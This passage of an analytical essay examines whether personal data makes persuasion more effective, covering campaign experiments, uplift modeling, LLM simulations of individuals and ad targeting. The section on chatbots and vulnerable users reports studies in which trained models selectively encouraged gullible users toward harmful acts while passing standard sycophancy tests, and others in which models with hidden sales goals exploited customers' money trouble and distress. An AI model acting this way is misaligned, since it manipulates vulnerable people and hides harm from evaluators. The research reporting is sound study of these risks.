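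In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, Stafford replotted data on personality-tailored ads and found that ratings depended far more on the ad itself, and on a person's general tendency to rate ads highly, than on whether the ad matched their personality. Stafford thinks campaigns would gain more from choosing better ads, but miss this opportunity because their young, highly political staff assume that what works on them will work on swing voters.

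Matching has shown much larger benefits in the wider psychological literature. Joyal-Desmarais's meta-analysis of 604 experiments found that matching messages to people's motivations had an average effect of about r = 0.20, larger than earlier reviews had found for matching on demographics. This is about 0.4 standard deviations, or 10 points on an agreement scale with a standard deviation of 25. An effect that size would exceed that of an entire conversation in the UK studies, so it is very unlikely to be the gain over a good uniform message. Some of it comes from comparing matched messages with mismatched ones, since experiments that made this comparison found larger effects.

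Selective publication could account for more of it. Coppock and colleagues point out that if journals had published only their statistically significant results on candidate ratings, readers would have seen four of the 59 experiments, one with a large positive effect and three in which the ads backfired. Theorists might then have tried to explain what was special about those ads or weeks, even though the variation across all 59 experiments was about what chance would produce.

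## Choosing whom to persuade

Audience selection, or choosing who gets a message, can work well even if tailoring adds almost nothing. It only requires some people to be easier to persuade than others, whereas tailoring requires people to differ in which message suits them.

Suppose the carbon tax campaign can afford to send a leaflet to 100 people. The leaflet would move 10% of the population by 20 points and everyone else by 2 points. If tailoring adds 0.43 points per person, as personal data did in the UK experiments, the campaign has these options:

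| Who gets the leaflet | Leaflet | Total movement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random people | Standard | 380 |
| 100 random people | Tailored | 423 |
| 100 of the most movable people | Standard | 2,000 |

Tailoring adds 43 points and perfect selection adds 1,620. Even far from perfect selection can add more than tailoring. Selecting a group with a user model would match the tailored leaflet if 12.4% of the people in it were movable, instead of 10%. If 30% were movable, the total would be 740.

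Selection only helps when the campaign can't reach everyone, or when contact puts some people off. In a town of 1,000 people, sending everyone the leaflet would produce 3,800 points of movement, and no other choice of recipients could produce more. Selection therefore matters a lot for canvassers, who can visit only a limited number of homes, and less for a chatbot that can talk to millions of people at once.

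The earlier formula for tailoring has a counterpart here. If effects follow a bell curve with spread s, and the user model's predictions of how far each person would move have accuracy r, then contacting the top tenth instead of random people adds about 1.75 × r × s points per person. The correlation c between messages doesn't appear, because there is only one message. Here are the three invented populations in which tailoring gained 0.43 points, assuming that the user model predicts movability as accurately as it predicts which message is better:

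| | Gain from tailoring | Gain from contacting the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Varied people, weak user model | 0.43 | 3.0 |
| Similar people, perfect user model | 0.43 | 3.0 |
| Varied people, near-interchangeable messages, perfect user model | 0.43 | 8.8 |

The gains from tailoring can be limited for two reasons. If everyone responds alike, as Coppock argues, selection adds little either. If people differ a lot but the same people are open to every message, tailoring is nearly useless, while selection is very valuable.

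### Predicting the effect of contact

To select people well, a campaign has to predict how much contact would change them, which is different from predicting what they think or will do. A leaflet won't change whether a committed supporter or a committed opponent backs the tax.

Predicting the change is called *uplift modeling*. It starts with an experiment that randomly assigns who gets contacted. A model then estimates which kinds of people contact affected most, and the campaign contacts more people like them.

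Many companies try to keep customers by predicting who is likely to leave and contacting those people. This can backfire, because some unhappy customers stay only out of inertia, and a call may prompt them to look for alternatives. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* reports a large experiment in which a company encouraged some customers to switch to the plan that would cost them least. Over the next three months, 10% of them left, compared with 6% of customers who got no recommendation. The researchers suggest that the recommendation made customers less reluctant to switch and drew their attention to how they had been using the service.

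Ascarza (2018), in *Retention Futility*, used field experiments with two companies to test whether companies should contact the customers most likely to leave. Choosing customers by their risk of leaving worked considerably worse than choosing them by their predicted response to the company's offer. A retention campaign that seems useless may therefore have a decent offer but be sending it to the wrong customers.

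### Which students to remind

Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, measured how much harm this mistake can do. They analyzed experiments in which the City University of New York and the nonprofit ideas42 sent community college students texts and emails about renewing their financial aid applications. In 2017, 25,167 students took part, and a random half got the reminders. About 37% of students renewed by the June deadline without reminders, and the reminders raised the rate by 6.4 percentage points.

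The researchers then estimated how much of this gain the university would have kept if it had reminded only half of the students:

| Half that gets reminders | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| Students least likely to renew on their own | Less than a third |
| Random students | 50% |
| Largest predicted effects, using a causal forest | 68% |
| Largest predicted effects, using a simpler model | 75% |

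Using the causal forest to choose which students to remind would have raised the renewal rate from 36.5% to 41.2%. Reminding the students least likely to renew, who seem the obvious people to help, would have raised it only to about 38.5%, less than reminding students chosen at random.

A *causal forest* is a machine-learning method that repeatedly divides people into groups, choosing the divisions where the effect of contact differs most between groups. It repeats this process thousands of times on different samples of the data. To predict the effect on one student, it compares reminded and unreminded students who often ended up in that student's group.

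The simpler model predicts how likely each student is to renew without a reminder, then assumes that a reminder multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. If the factor were 1.3, a student with a 50% chance of renewing would rise to 56.5%, but one with a 5% chance would rise only to 6.4%, and one with a 95% chance would gain about one point. The model therefore selects students in the middle, who may need only a reminder.

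The simpler model probably did better because effects are hard to estimate. Every student who got no reminder helps to show how likely similar students are to renew without one. An effect is the difference between the renewal rates with and without a reminder, so estimates of it are much noisier, and it varies only modestly between students. Across both years of the experiment, the real differences in effect were only about 55% to 79% as large as the causal forest predicted.

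Predicted outcomes can still be useful for selection. Choosing the students *most* likely to renew worked fairly well, and better than the causal forest when the university could remind a large share of students. But it took an experiment to learn whether to start with the students most likely to renew or those least likely to.

In the leaflet example, the most movable half of the population would provide 74% of the total effect, close to what the simpler model achieved. Differences that large between people therefore seem realistic, at least for reminders. The student figures don't show whether most of the effect comes from a small minority, as it does in the example. Athey and colleagues also found no sign that reminders discouraged anyone, so a university that can text everyone cheaply should probably do so.

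### Searching for persuadable voters

Finding persuadable voters is harder because there are so few of them. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier studies with nine new ones, covering mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising in American elections. Its best estimate of the average effect of this contact on whom people vote for in a general election is zero. For contact in the last two months before an election, the earlier studies suggested that campaigns persuade about one voter in 800.

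Some voters could respond well even when the average effect is near zero. Kalla and Broockman discuss three possible exceptions close to an election, and in each the campaign had worked unusually hard to find persuadable voters.

Before the 2008 Senate election in Oregon, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters to find those who shared its position. Many of them didn't realize that the Republican incumbent did not consistently support abortion rights. The group mailed this information only to the voters it had identified, and the mailing moved their vote by an estimated 3.9 percentage points. The method worked on an issue many voters cared about, with a senator whose views differed from those of most voters in the state. It is hard to repeat on a large scale because most voters don't answer surveys.

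The other two cases come from 2016 and involve Working America, an affiliate of the AFL-CIO labor federation. In North Carolina, its canvassers left flyers attacking the Republican governor over a law that restricted which bathrooms transgender people could use. In an experiment, the flyers appeared to win over Black voters but put off white voters, which the organization had not expected. It then dropped many white voters from its list. The estimated average effect was 3.7 points before the change and 3.5 points after, and both intervals include zero, so there is no sign that the new list raised the average.

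In a first experiment in Ohio, canvassing had no effect on the presidential race. Working America used the results to look for the most persuadable voters and concentrated on them. The later canvassing moved the vote by an estimated 2.75 points (interval 0.3 to 5.2). This estimate is less reliable than one from an experiment because it compares changes in opinion between voters the canvassers reached and voters they didn't, without random assignment.

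Kalla and Broockman warn that all three exceptions could be flukes. The Ohio result looks less convincing when considered with the other races in which Working America used the same approach. Across the presidential and Senate races in Ohio and North Carolina, the average effect after the search for persuadable voters was about 0.9 points, with a standard error of about 1 point, which is compatible with either a useful gain from selection or no gain.

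Their short brief for campaigns, *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*, is much more optimistic. It reports that experiments helped Working America win an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race and 9.3 in another state's Senate race. Part of the discrepancy may arise because the brief counts a voter who switches sides as two votes, one lost by the opponent and one gained by the campaign. Doubling the Ohio estimate gives about 5.5 votes, close to the brief's 5.6. But in the full paper, the largest estimate for Working America's canvassing in a Senate race near election day is 2.5 points, and doubling that gives 5 votes, well short of 9.3.

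### Can campaigns tell who is persuadable?

The campaign experiments give little reason to trust guesses about who is persuadable. Kalla and Broockman found no consistent effect on political independents, who seem an obvious choice, and no other group that was reliably persuadable from one election to the next. A campaign may have to run a new experiment for each race, which few can afford.

Persuadability also changes over time. In late August 2016, Working America's canvassing increased support for the Democratic candidate in Ohio's Senate race by 5.9 points. By the election the effect had vanished, and similar canvassing closer to election day had no detectable effect even immediately afterwards. A model that correctly identified persuadable voters from the August data could therefore have been no help in choosing whom to canvass in November.

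The largest test of a campaign's own choice of whom to persuade took place in 2020. Acronym, a left-leaning nonprofit, spent $8.9 million over eight months on online ads against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden, and withheld the ads from a random group of voters. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for 1,999,282 people in five battleground states. The people the ad platforms could identify received an average of 754 ads each.

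Acronym selected voters with mid-range scores for Trump support and likelihood of voting, and later excluded those who were both highly educated and attentive to politics. These scores predict opinions and behavior, not the effect of an ad. The campaign's estimated overall effect on turnout was −0.06 percentage points, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.17.

The Trump support scores seemed to predict some differences in how people responded to the ads, which raised turnout by 0.4 points among people leaning toward Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among those leaning toward Trump. Chance would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time (P = 0.036). The researchers added this comparison to their plan after seeing early-voting data but before seeing final turnout. Even if the gap is real, it is small. At about $2.70 per targeted voter, each extra vote among the Biden leaners would have cost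 about $670.

This is weak evidence about persuasion, because Aggarwal and colleagues couldn't observe whom people voted for. The ads might have changed how some people in the middle of the scale voted without changing turnout there. But the result shows that a campaign can classify two million people as persuadable, show them hundreds of ads each, and barely affect whether they vote.

### Chatbots and vulnerable users

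People come to a popular chatbot, so it doesn't have to choose whom to contact. Selection then means using a tactic on only some users. Advertisers can do something similar with the audience data they buy, but a chatbot may get the information it needs from the conversation.

In an early demonstration, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn approval from simulated users. In one setting, the users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as taking drugs. Most rewarded sensible advice, but a minority, whose descriptions suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement to give in.

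Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It scores highest by telling the groups apart, because either encouraging everyone or giving everyone sensible advice would displease one group. This model and the original showed no difference on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, presumably because so few users would have triggered the harmful replies.

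The experiment shows that training can produce this kind of selection without anyone intending it. It doesn't show how many real people would reward harmful advice or how easily a model could recognize them. Williams and colleagues simulated all the users, decided which ones would be susceptible, and gave those users recognizable traits.

More recent models may exploit vulnerable people simply because a company gives them something to sell. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models a hidden sales goal and had them respond to invented customers. In one case, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a sales goal, the model always recommended the refund. When the company instructed it to promote the voucher, it used the customer's money trouble as a reason to take the voucher.

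Fourteen of the models pushed the company's preferred option, and 12 used customers' distress or money trouble to do so. To check that the models were responding to vulnerability, Jiang and colleagues compared each message with one that said the opposite, such as that money was not an issue. Among the nine open models, the sales goal increased exploitative replies by 10.4 percentage points more for customers with money trouble than for customers without it. The difference was 6.7 points for distress. But the models were less likely to use a customer's lack of knowledge than their expertise, and having nobody to talk to made no difference.

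These results are based on what the models wrote, without data on what customers did. A model may use someone's money trouble because it makes a convenient argument, even if people with money trouble are no easier to persuade. So the results are evidence that models can single people out, but not that they can predict who will change their mind.

### Movable people and important decisions

The people who move furthest may still not do what the persuader wants. Suppose the most movable people in the leaflet example start at 10 on the agreement scale. A leaflet moves them to 30, and they still vote against the carbon tax. Moving somebody else from 49 to 51 adds only 2 points to the total but might win a vote. In the petition experiments, attitudes changed mostly among non-supporters, but the extra signatures came mostly from supporters. A campaign that selected people by how far their attitudes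 would move could therefore collect fewer signatures.

Elections have a similar problem. Kalla and Broockman estimate that campaign contact moves votes by about 3.2 points on ballot measures but has roughly zero effect in general elections, where voters have a party label to guide them. A Senate campaign can't switch to the more persuadable ballot-measure voters, because it needs votes in its own race.

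Selection is least useful when the decision depends on one person. If the carbon tax can't pass without the support of a particular committee chair, it doesn't help to know that a thousand other people would be easier to convince. The campaign has to persuade the chair, and personal data can only help it decide what to say.

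## Predicting opinions and predicting what changes them

A campaign that has to persuade one committee chair could build a simulation of the chair from speeches, votes and interviews, try a hundred arguments on it, and use the most persuasive one in the real meeting. A simulation that responded to arguments as the chair does would be close to a perfect user model. Language models have become much better at simulating individuals since 2024, but researchers have mostly tested whether they can predict what people think, while a persuader needs to know what would change people's minds.

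### What a survey leaves out

A survey records what Dana thinks of the carbon tax without the cost message. The message's effect on her also depends on what she would think after reading it.

Suppose Dana and Omar give identical answers to 500 survey questions, and both rate the tax at 20 out of 100. With the effects from the earlier example, Dana would end at 28 after the cost message and 23 after the fairness message, while Omar would end at 24 and 27. A simulation could predict all 1,000 of their answers correctly without showing which message to send to each of them. People who respond differently to messages usually differ in some other way too, and a long survey might pick up that difference. But researchers have to measure how much people's opinions reveal about how messages affect them.

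A simulation can also look accurate while ignoring how a message's effect differs from person to person, because those differences make up so little of the variation in opinions. Suppose opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points and the message's effects have a standard deviation of 5. The variance (the standard deviation squared) is 625 for opinions and 25 for effects, or 4% as much. If the effects have a standard deviation of only 1.7 points, the share is under 0.5%. A simulation that knew everyone's starting opinion and assumed the message moved everyone equally would miss only this small share of the variation, but it is the share that a personalized campaign needs to predict.

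### Agents built from interviews

The best-known simulations are in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on social issues. The researchers then gave a language model each person's transcript and told it to answer questions as that person would. Such a simulation is called a *generative agent*.

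In 2024, the agents scored 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this score is the agents' accuracy divided by the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers two weeks later, not the share of answers the agents got right.

Park and colleagues have since rerun the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model. These are the results on 150 survey questions:

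| Basis for the prediction | Matches the person's answer | As a share of the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

People's inconsistency limits how accurate any simulation can appear, because their answers depend partly on a passing mood, a misread question or a toss-up between two options. If people give their usual answer to a yes/no question 88.4% of the time, they will give the same answer twice about 79.5% of the time (0.884² + 0.116²). A simulation that always predicted the usual answer would be right 88.4% of the time, the highest score possible. A very good simulation could therefore beat the 79.5% retest score but could not get near 100%.

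Dividing by the retest score makes even poor simulations look good. Predicting the most common answer for everyone scores 75% on this measure without using any information about the individual. Adding demographics raises the score by about one point, which supports the criticism that many persuasion experiments used profiles with too little information about each person.

The interviews helped much more, but they didn't need to be long. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so a fifth of the transcript provided about three-quarters of the full transcript's benefit over demographics. This suggests that a persuader doesn't need the longest possible record of someone's life, at least for predicting survey answers.

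Richer profiles did not help predict people's choices in five economic games with real stakes, such as deciding how much money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations were off by an average of 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28, and when participants played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their original ones by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on them when incentives change. That would seriously limit a persuader who wants a donation or a vote.

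### Digital twins and unfamiliar questions

A language model set up to answer as a particular person is also called a *digital twin*. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave twins a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited 1,784 people who had already answered more than 500 questions to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. They gave each person's twin that person's earlier answers and asked it the same new questions.

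| What the model had | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale, so 0.748 means being off by about 25 points out of 100 on average. Random answers score 0.629. By this measure, twins given 500 answers did no better than twins given 14 demographic facts. The extra answers did improve the correlation, which measures whether the twins of people with above-average scores also tend to score above average. But a correlation of 0.20 leaves most of the differences between people unexplained.

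Park and colleagues' agents did better partly because the test questions were closer to the information the agents had been given. The interviews stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. The newer model may also have helped. Peng and colleagues had found that twins tend to give stereotyped answers, and Park and colleagues saw the same problem in agents given only demographics. But when agents were given interviews and surveys, their answers matched the real person's 73% of the time and those of a simulation not based on any particular person only 64% of the time. A new argument about a carbon tax is probably more like Peng and colleagues' unfamiliar questions than like another standard survey question.

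In the Pew Research Center report *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) found that simulated survey respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups. Because of this stereotyping, a campaign that relied on these simulations would tailor its messages too much and needlessly send some people a weaker one.

The data in these studies was also unusually good, because people had spent hours describing themselves to researchers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) notes that published work had not included digital twins built from the mixed records companies already hold, such as customer databases and loyalty programs.

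### Realistic answers with the wrong effects

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether simulations with more realistic answers also predict treatment effects better. They used an experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries, which compared a control group with 11 psychological interventions meant to strengthen climate beliefs, support for climate policy and climate-friendly behavior. Three language models simulated every participant from a profile.

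Li and Ji found that the models' predictions of participants' answers were off by 24 to 26 points out of 100, about as much as those of two ordinary regressions (23 to 24). But the models' estimates of the interventions' average effects were off by about 9 points, compared with only about 4 for the regressions. The regressions had the advantage of learning from real participants' answers, but they predicted answers only slightly better than the models did. An error of 9 points is about as large as the average effect of a whole conversation in the UK persuasion studies.

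Making the simulated answers more realistic often made the predicted effects less accurate. When Li and Ji showed the models examples from similar real people, the simulated answers came closer to the real ones, but the error in the predicted effects grew in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. Asking the models to reason from a psychological theory about values, beliefs and norms reduced that error in eight of nine, although it didn't consistently make the answers more realistic. A campaign that chose the simulation that best reproduced opinions would have chosen the wrong one for testing messages.

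Simulated people also acted on their beliefs more than the real participants did. The correlation between climate beliefs and climate-friendly action was 0.11 among the participants, 0.39 in the basic simulations and 0.75 in those that used the psychological theory. When Li and Ji rewrote interventions to argue the opposite way, the predicted effects on attitudes generally shifted as expected, but the predicted effects on behavior followed no consistent pattern.

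The three models were small and are now outdated, so current models may predict these effects better. But a high score for reproducing opinions would not show that they do.

### Forecasting average effects

Language models are already good at predicting which messages work better on average. For the 2024 working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments with 105,165 American participants. They had GPT-4 simulate how people would respond under each condition, then compared the simulated responses to predict each effect. Across 476 effects, the predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real results, matching or beating human forecasters.

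GPT-4 was less accurate at predicting the sizes of the effects. Steve Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary on the later *Nature* version that its predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts worked better than using either alone.

Park and colleagues' study included simulations of five published experiments. With rich profiles, the simulated effects had a correlation of 0.92 with the real ones but were typically 4.9 times too large, compared with 8.2 times too large with demographics alone. Rich profiles didn't clearly improve the ranking of effects, since a short paragraph about each person worked about as well. Five experiments are too few to say much about small differences in ranking, but this is what one would expect if average effects depend mostly on the message and little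 on who receives it.

Human professionals set a low baseline for predicting which messages persuade. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, asked people who work in politics to predict how well messages would do. The test covered 172 messages on 21 issues, and the professionals did no better than laypeople, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024).

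Expertise helped more in *Politicizing mask-wearing*, where 1,034 people forecast how seven messages about masks would affect Republicans and Democrats. Academics and practitioners made better predictions than laypeople, but every group overestimated the effects. The forecasts were less accurate for Democrats, partly because the messages did not affect them.

Better forecasts of averages help a campaign find a stronger uniform message, which personalized messages then have to outperform. These forecasts can also help harmful campaigns. Bickley reports that the researchers tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to get a COVID vaccine, and warns that a model might rank such posts even if it refused to write them.

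A forecaster can even predict the average effect of every message correctly while being wrong about each person. Suppose the cost message would move Dana 8 points and Omar 4, and the fairness message would move Dana 3 points and Omar 7. A forecaster that swaps the two people still predicts the correct averages, 6 points for cost and 5 for fairness. But a campaign that followed its forecasts would send Dana the fairness message and Omar the cost message, moving them by 3.5 points on average. Sending the cost message to both people would move them by 6.

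Accurate forecasts for separate groups don't solve this problem. According to Bickley, GPT-4 did broadly well across demographic groups in the *Nature* study. But if the groups respond similarly, a forecast that ignored group membership would do about equally well for all of them.

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, looked at differences in response more directly. They had GPT-4o simulate participants in three foreign-policy experiments, including one on whether people take more risks when a choice mentions lives lost instead of lives saved. The simulations predicted the direction of the average effect correctly in all three. They matched the human results on who responded more strongly only where neither showed a detectable difference. A model that predicted each person's response perfectly would produce this result if everyone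 responded alike, but so would a model that couldn't detect any differences between people.

### Predicting whose mind a comment will change

*Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* comes closest to predicting what persuades an individual. It uses data from r/ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum that the Zurich researchers used. The task is to predict whether a comment earned a delta for changing the poster's view, given the post and the poster's earlier writing on Reddit, which averaged 784 posts and comments per person.

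The system uses three models. The first is a language model that reads the post and writes a question about its author, such as whether they value individual autonomy over collective benefit in healthcare. The system uses the question to find relevant earlier posts, which the second model summarizes in a profile. The third model then predicts whether the comment will succeed. The researchers trained the second model to write profiles that led to correct predictions, and the first to write questions that found the posts needed for those profiles.

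When Llama-3.3-70B made the predictions, profiles raised the F1 score from 0.33 to 0.47. F1 combines the share of successful comments that the model identifies with the share of comments it predicts will succeed that actually do. With profiles limited to demographics, the score was only 0.38, which again suggests that demographics are the wrong data.

A second measure shows a much smaller improvement. Given a random pair of comments, one that earned a delta and one that didn't, the model rated the successful one higher 65% of the time without personal data and 68% of the time with a profile. With GPT-4o mini, the figure fell from 64% to 63%. F1 depends on how readily a model predicts success, so part of the rise from 0.33 to 0.47 may come from predicting success more often rather than from telling people apart better.

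Even the three-point improvement may not come from matching arguments to people. The comparison mixes comments made to different users, so a profile could improve predictions just by showing who changes their mind easily, which helps only with choosing whom to persuade. A better test would take comments on the same post and compare predictions made with the poster's history, another user's history, and no history. Reddit users also choose which posts to answer, so the arguments each person receives are not a random sample.

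The researchers also scored how useful each earlier post was for making predictions, and the scores from different models were almost uncorrelated. They conclude that each model needs its own way of finding useful posts. But the scores may be largely noise, because if someone's history contained clear evidence of what persuades them, different models should find at least some of the same posts useful.

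### Why a poor prediction is hard to interpret

If persuasion affects everyone about equally, even a good user model could predict opinions but not individual differences in effects. Opinions differ enormously between people, so a simulation has plenty to predict, but the effects may hardly vary. AI's failure to predict these differences is therefore not enough to show that user models are weak.

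Researchers usually check an effect predictor by comparing its predictions with how far people's opinions moved, but most of that movement is noise. Park and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between people's answers two weeks apart on questions with ordered options. If agreement scores were equally consistent and had a standard deviation of 25, random changes between two answers would have a standard deviation of about 17 points, far more than any plausible spread in a message's effects.

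Here is what a test would find in two of the invented populations from earlier. Accuracy now means the correlation between predicted and true effects of one message:

| | Spread of effects | True accuracy | Correlation with observed movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied people, weak user model | 5 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Similar people, perfect user model | 1.7 | 1 | 0.10 |

Both predictors would appear to fail, even though the second makes no mistakes. No predictor could reach a correlation above 0.28 in the first population or 0.10 in the second. If people answered more consistently over the few minutes of a persuasion experiment, all of these figures would be higher, but the two predictors would still look much the same.

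Researchers can learn how accurately opinions can be predicted by asking people the same question again. They can't repeat the measurement for an argument's effect on an individual, because the person has already heard the argument the second time. So when a model predicts these effects poorly, researchers can't tell how far its score is from the best possible one, as they can with opinions.

Research on simulating opinions shows that language models can represent an individual when given an interview with that person, at least for survey answers. This weakens one version of the weak-model reading, that the models can't represent individuals at all. Whether the same information would help them choose an argument remains unclear, because these studies scored predictions of answers for each person but scored predictions of effects only as averages or differences between groups.

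### The data an effect predictor would need

To learn how arguments affect particular people, a model would need detailed information about many people, each randomly assigned several different arguments. It would also need a measure of what each argument changed, preferably covering more than attitudes. Existing datasets have some of these features.

Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, assembled 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. Training on these responses improved predictions of how people respond in new studies. But the dataset has only about seven responses per person, and seven answers given after one message are little evidence of how the same person would respond to a different one. A model trained to predict answers also mostly learns what people already think, because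 treatment effects account for so little of the variation in answers.

Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues analyzed an archive of campaign ad tests from the platform Swayable. The archive is large enough to compare the ads' average effects, but it has only about 800 people per ad, before they are divided into subgroups. The UK researchers' reward model had even less training data on each issue. Reddit has long personal histories and many arguments, but its users aren't randomly assigned the arguments they read.

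Peng and colleagues' public dataset perhaps has the most useful structure. Its 1,784 participants had already answered 500 questions each when they took part in an average of seven or eight further studies. However, those studies tested digital twins and did not compare arguments on the same issue.

Learning about one person directly would take far more than eight studies. Suppose a researcher wants to establish that Dana moves 5 points further after arguments about cost than after arguments about fairness. With the noise assumed above, reducing the standard error to 2.5 points would take about 96 arguments of each kind, with Dana rating her opinion before and after every one. If her answers were much steadier, with a retest correlation of 0.95, it would still take 20 of each. Her views would also change along the way, and she would probably tire of the subject.

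A model can reduce this burden by learning from people who resemble Dana, but then it has to identify which similarities matter. If Omar gave the same 500 answers as she did, the model would rank him as her best match.

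## Behavioral targeting in online advertising

Online advertisers have far more data for predicting what persuades people than persuasion researchers do. They can record what millions of people read and buy, show them ads, and see what they do next. Better predictions also earn them money. If rich personal data can make messages much more effective, the effect should show up in advertising.

*Behavioral targeting* means using records of what people have done online to decide which ads they see. It can involve both audience selection and personalization. A platform might use Dana's browsing history to show a heat pump ad to her instead of to Omar, or to choose which of two heat pump ads she sees.

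Studies of the value of behavioral targeting measure three different things: what a website earns from showing an ad, what an advertiser pays for each extra customer, and how much an ad changes what a person does. The dispute about user models concerns the third, which is the hardest to measure.

### How an ad reaches Dana

Suppose Dana looks at heat pumps on a shop's website. The page may contain a pixel, a piece of code that notifies an ad platform of her visit. One such platform is Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Information about what people do outside the platform is called *off-site data*, and the platform can use it to find other people similar to them. In an example from the Becker Friedman Institute, one person buys a pair of shoes, and Facebook shows an ad for the shoes to someone its algorithm considers similar.

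Advertising companies can also track people with third-party cookies, small text files stored in a browser to recognize the same person across many websites. Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti (2019) explain in *Online Tracking and Publishers’ Revenues* that the companies use the resulting browsing history to sort people into segments, such as car lovers, and that advertisers bid to reach them.

Each time Dana opens a page with space for an ad, an auction decides which one she sees. On Meta, the winner depends on the advertiser's bid, the ad's quality and a prediction of how likely the person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click or buy (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025, *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*). If an installer would pay $50 for a sale, showing the ad to someone with a 1-in-1,000 chance of buying is worth 5 cents, while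 showing it to someone with a 1-in-10,000 chance is worth half a cent.

As in the customer retention experiments, choosing people by what they are likely to do can miss the ones a message would affect most. Here are invented figures for 100,000 people like Dana and 100,000 like Omar:

| | Buyers without the ad | Buyers with the ad | Extra buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People like Dana | 97 | 100 | 3 |
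| People like Omar | 4 | 10 | 6 |

A platform that looks for likely buyers would show the ad to people like Dana, even though the ad produces twice as many extra sales among people like Omar. A report that counted every purchase that followed the ad would make this choice look excellent.

### What websites earn from tracking

Marotta and colleagues analyzed millions of ads sold over one week on the websites of a large media company. After adjusting for other differences between visitors, they found that the company earned only about 4% more from an ad when the visitor had a cookie, or 8 cents more per thousand ads.

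Experiments have found much larger effects. Ravichandran and Korula (2019), in *Effect of disabling third-party cookies on publisher revenue*, reported a test in which Google, their employer, disabled personalized ads for a small random share of users. Gu, Johnson and Kobayashi (2025), in *Can Privacy Technologies Replace Cookies?*, used a later Google experiment that removed third-party cookies for some randomly chosen Chrome users.

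| Study | Websites | Loss of ad revenue without cookies |
|---|---|---|
| Marotta and colleagues | One media company | About 4% |
| Ravichandran and Korula | 500 largest publishers selling through Google | 52% |
| Gu and colleagues | More than 5,000 publishers | 29% |

Gu and colleagues put the loss at about 35% in the published version of their study, according to Boston University's *Should You Accept Internet Cookies?*. Google had an interest in showing that cookies are valuable, and the Center for Industry Self-Regulation helped fund the Boston University study. Still, random assignment makes these results more convincing than the 4% figure, because people who block cookies may differ from other visitors in ways that Marotta and colleagues couldn't adjust for.

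The experiments may still exaggerate the effect of removing everyone's cookies. When only some users lose them, advertisers can spend their budgets on everyone else. Kircher, Grossman and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Interventions and Publishers’ Revenues*, found signs of this after Apple began blocking third-party cookies in all iPhone browsers in September 2020. They compared ads on iPhones with ads on Android phones, using a random sample of 100,000 ads a month. Websites' revenue per ad fell temporarily on iPhones and rose temporarily on desktop computers, where advertisers could still track most people.

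Advertisers seem to have found other ways to track people, so the recovery doesn't show that they can manage without personal data. Kircher and colleagues also describe short-term studies of App Tracking Transparency, a separate Apple policy that restricts tracking by apps. One estimate is that app developers' revenue per ad fell by 20%.

None of these figures measures how persuasive an ad is. Advertisers may pay less for an ad without a cookie because they can't check whether it led to a sale, even if the ad works equally well. Better targeting can also reduce a website's revenue by leaving fewer bidders for each narrow segment. Much of what advertisers spend may also never reach the website. When *Guardian* staff bought ads in their own newspaper in 2016, as little as 30% of the money reached the paper, according to EFF, a digital rights group.

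Ravichandran and Korula report one direct reaction from users, who clicked to close ads 21% more often when the ads were not personalized. But personal data changed which products people saw, not just how the ads described them. Someone who closes an ad for golf clubs probably doesn't want golf clubs, however well the ad is written.

### What advertisers pay for an extra customer

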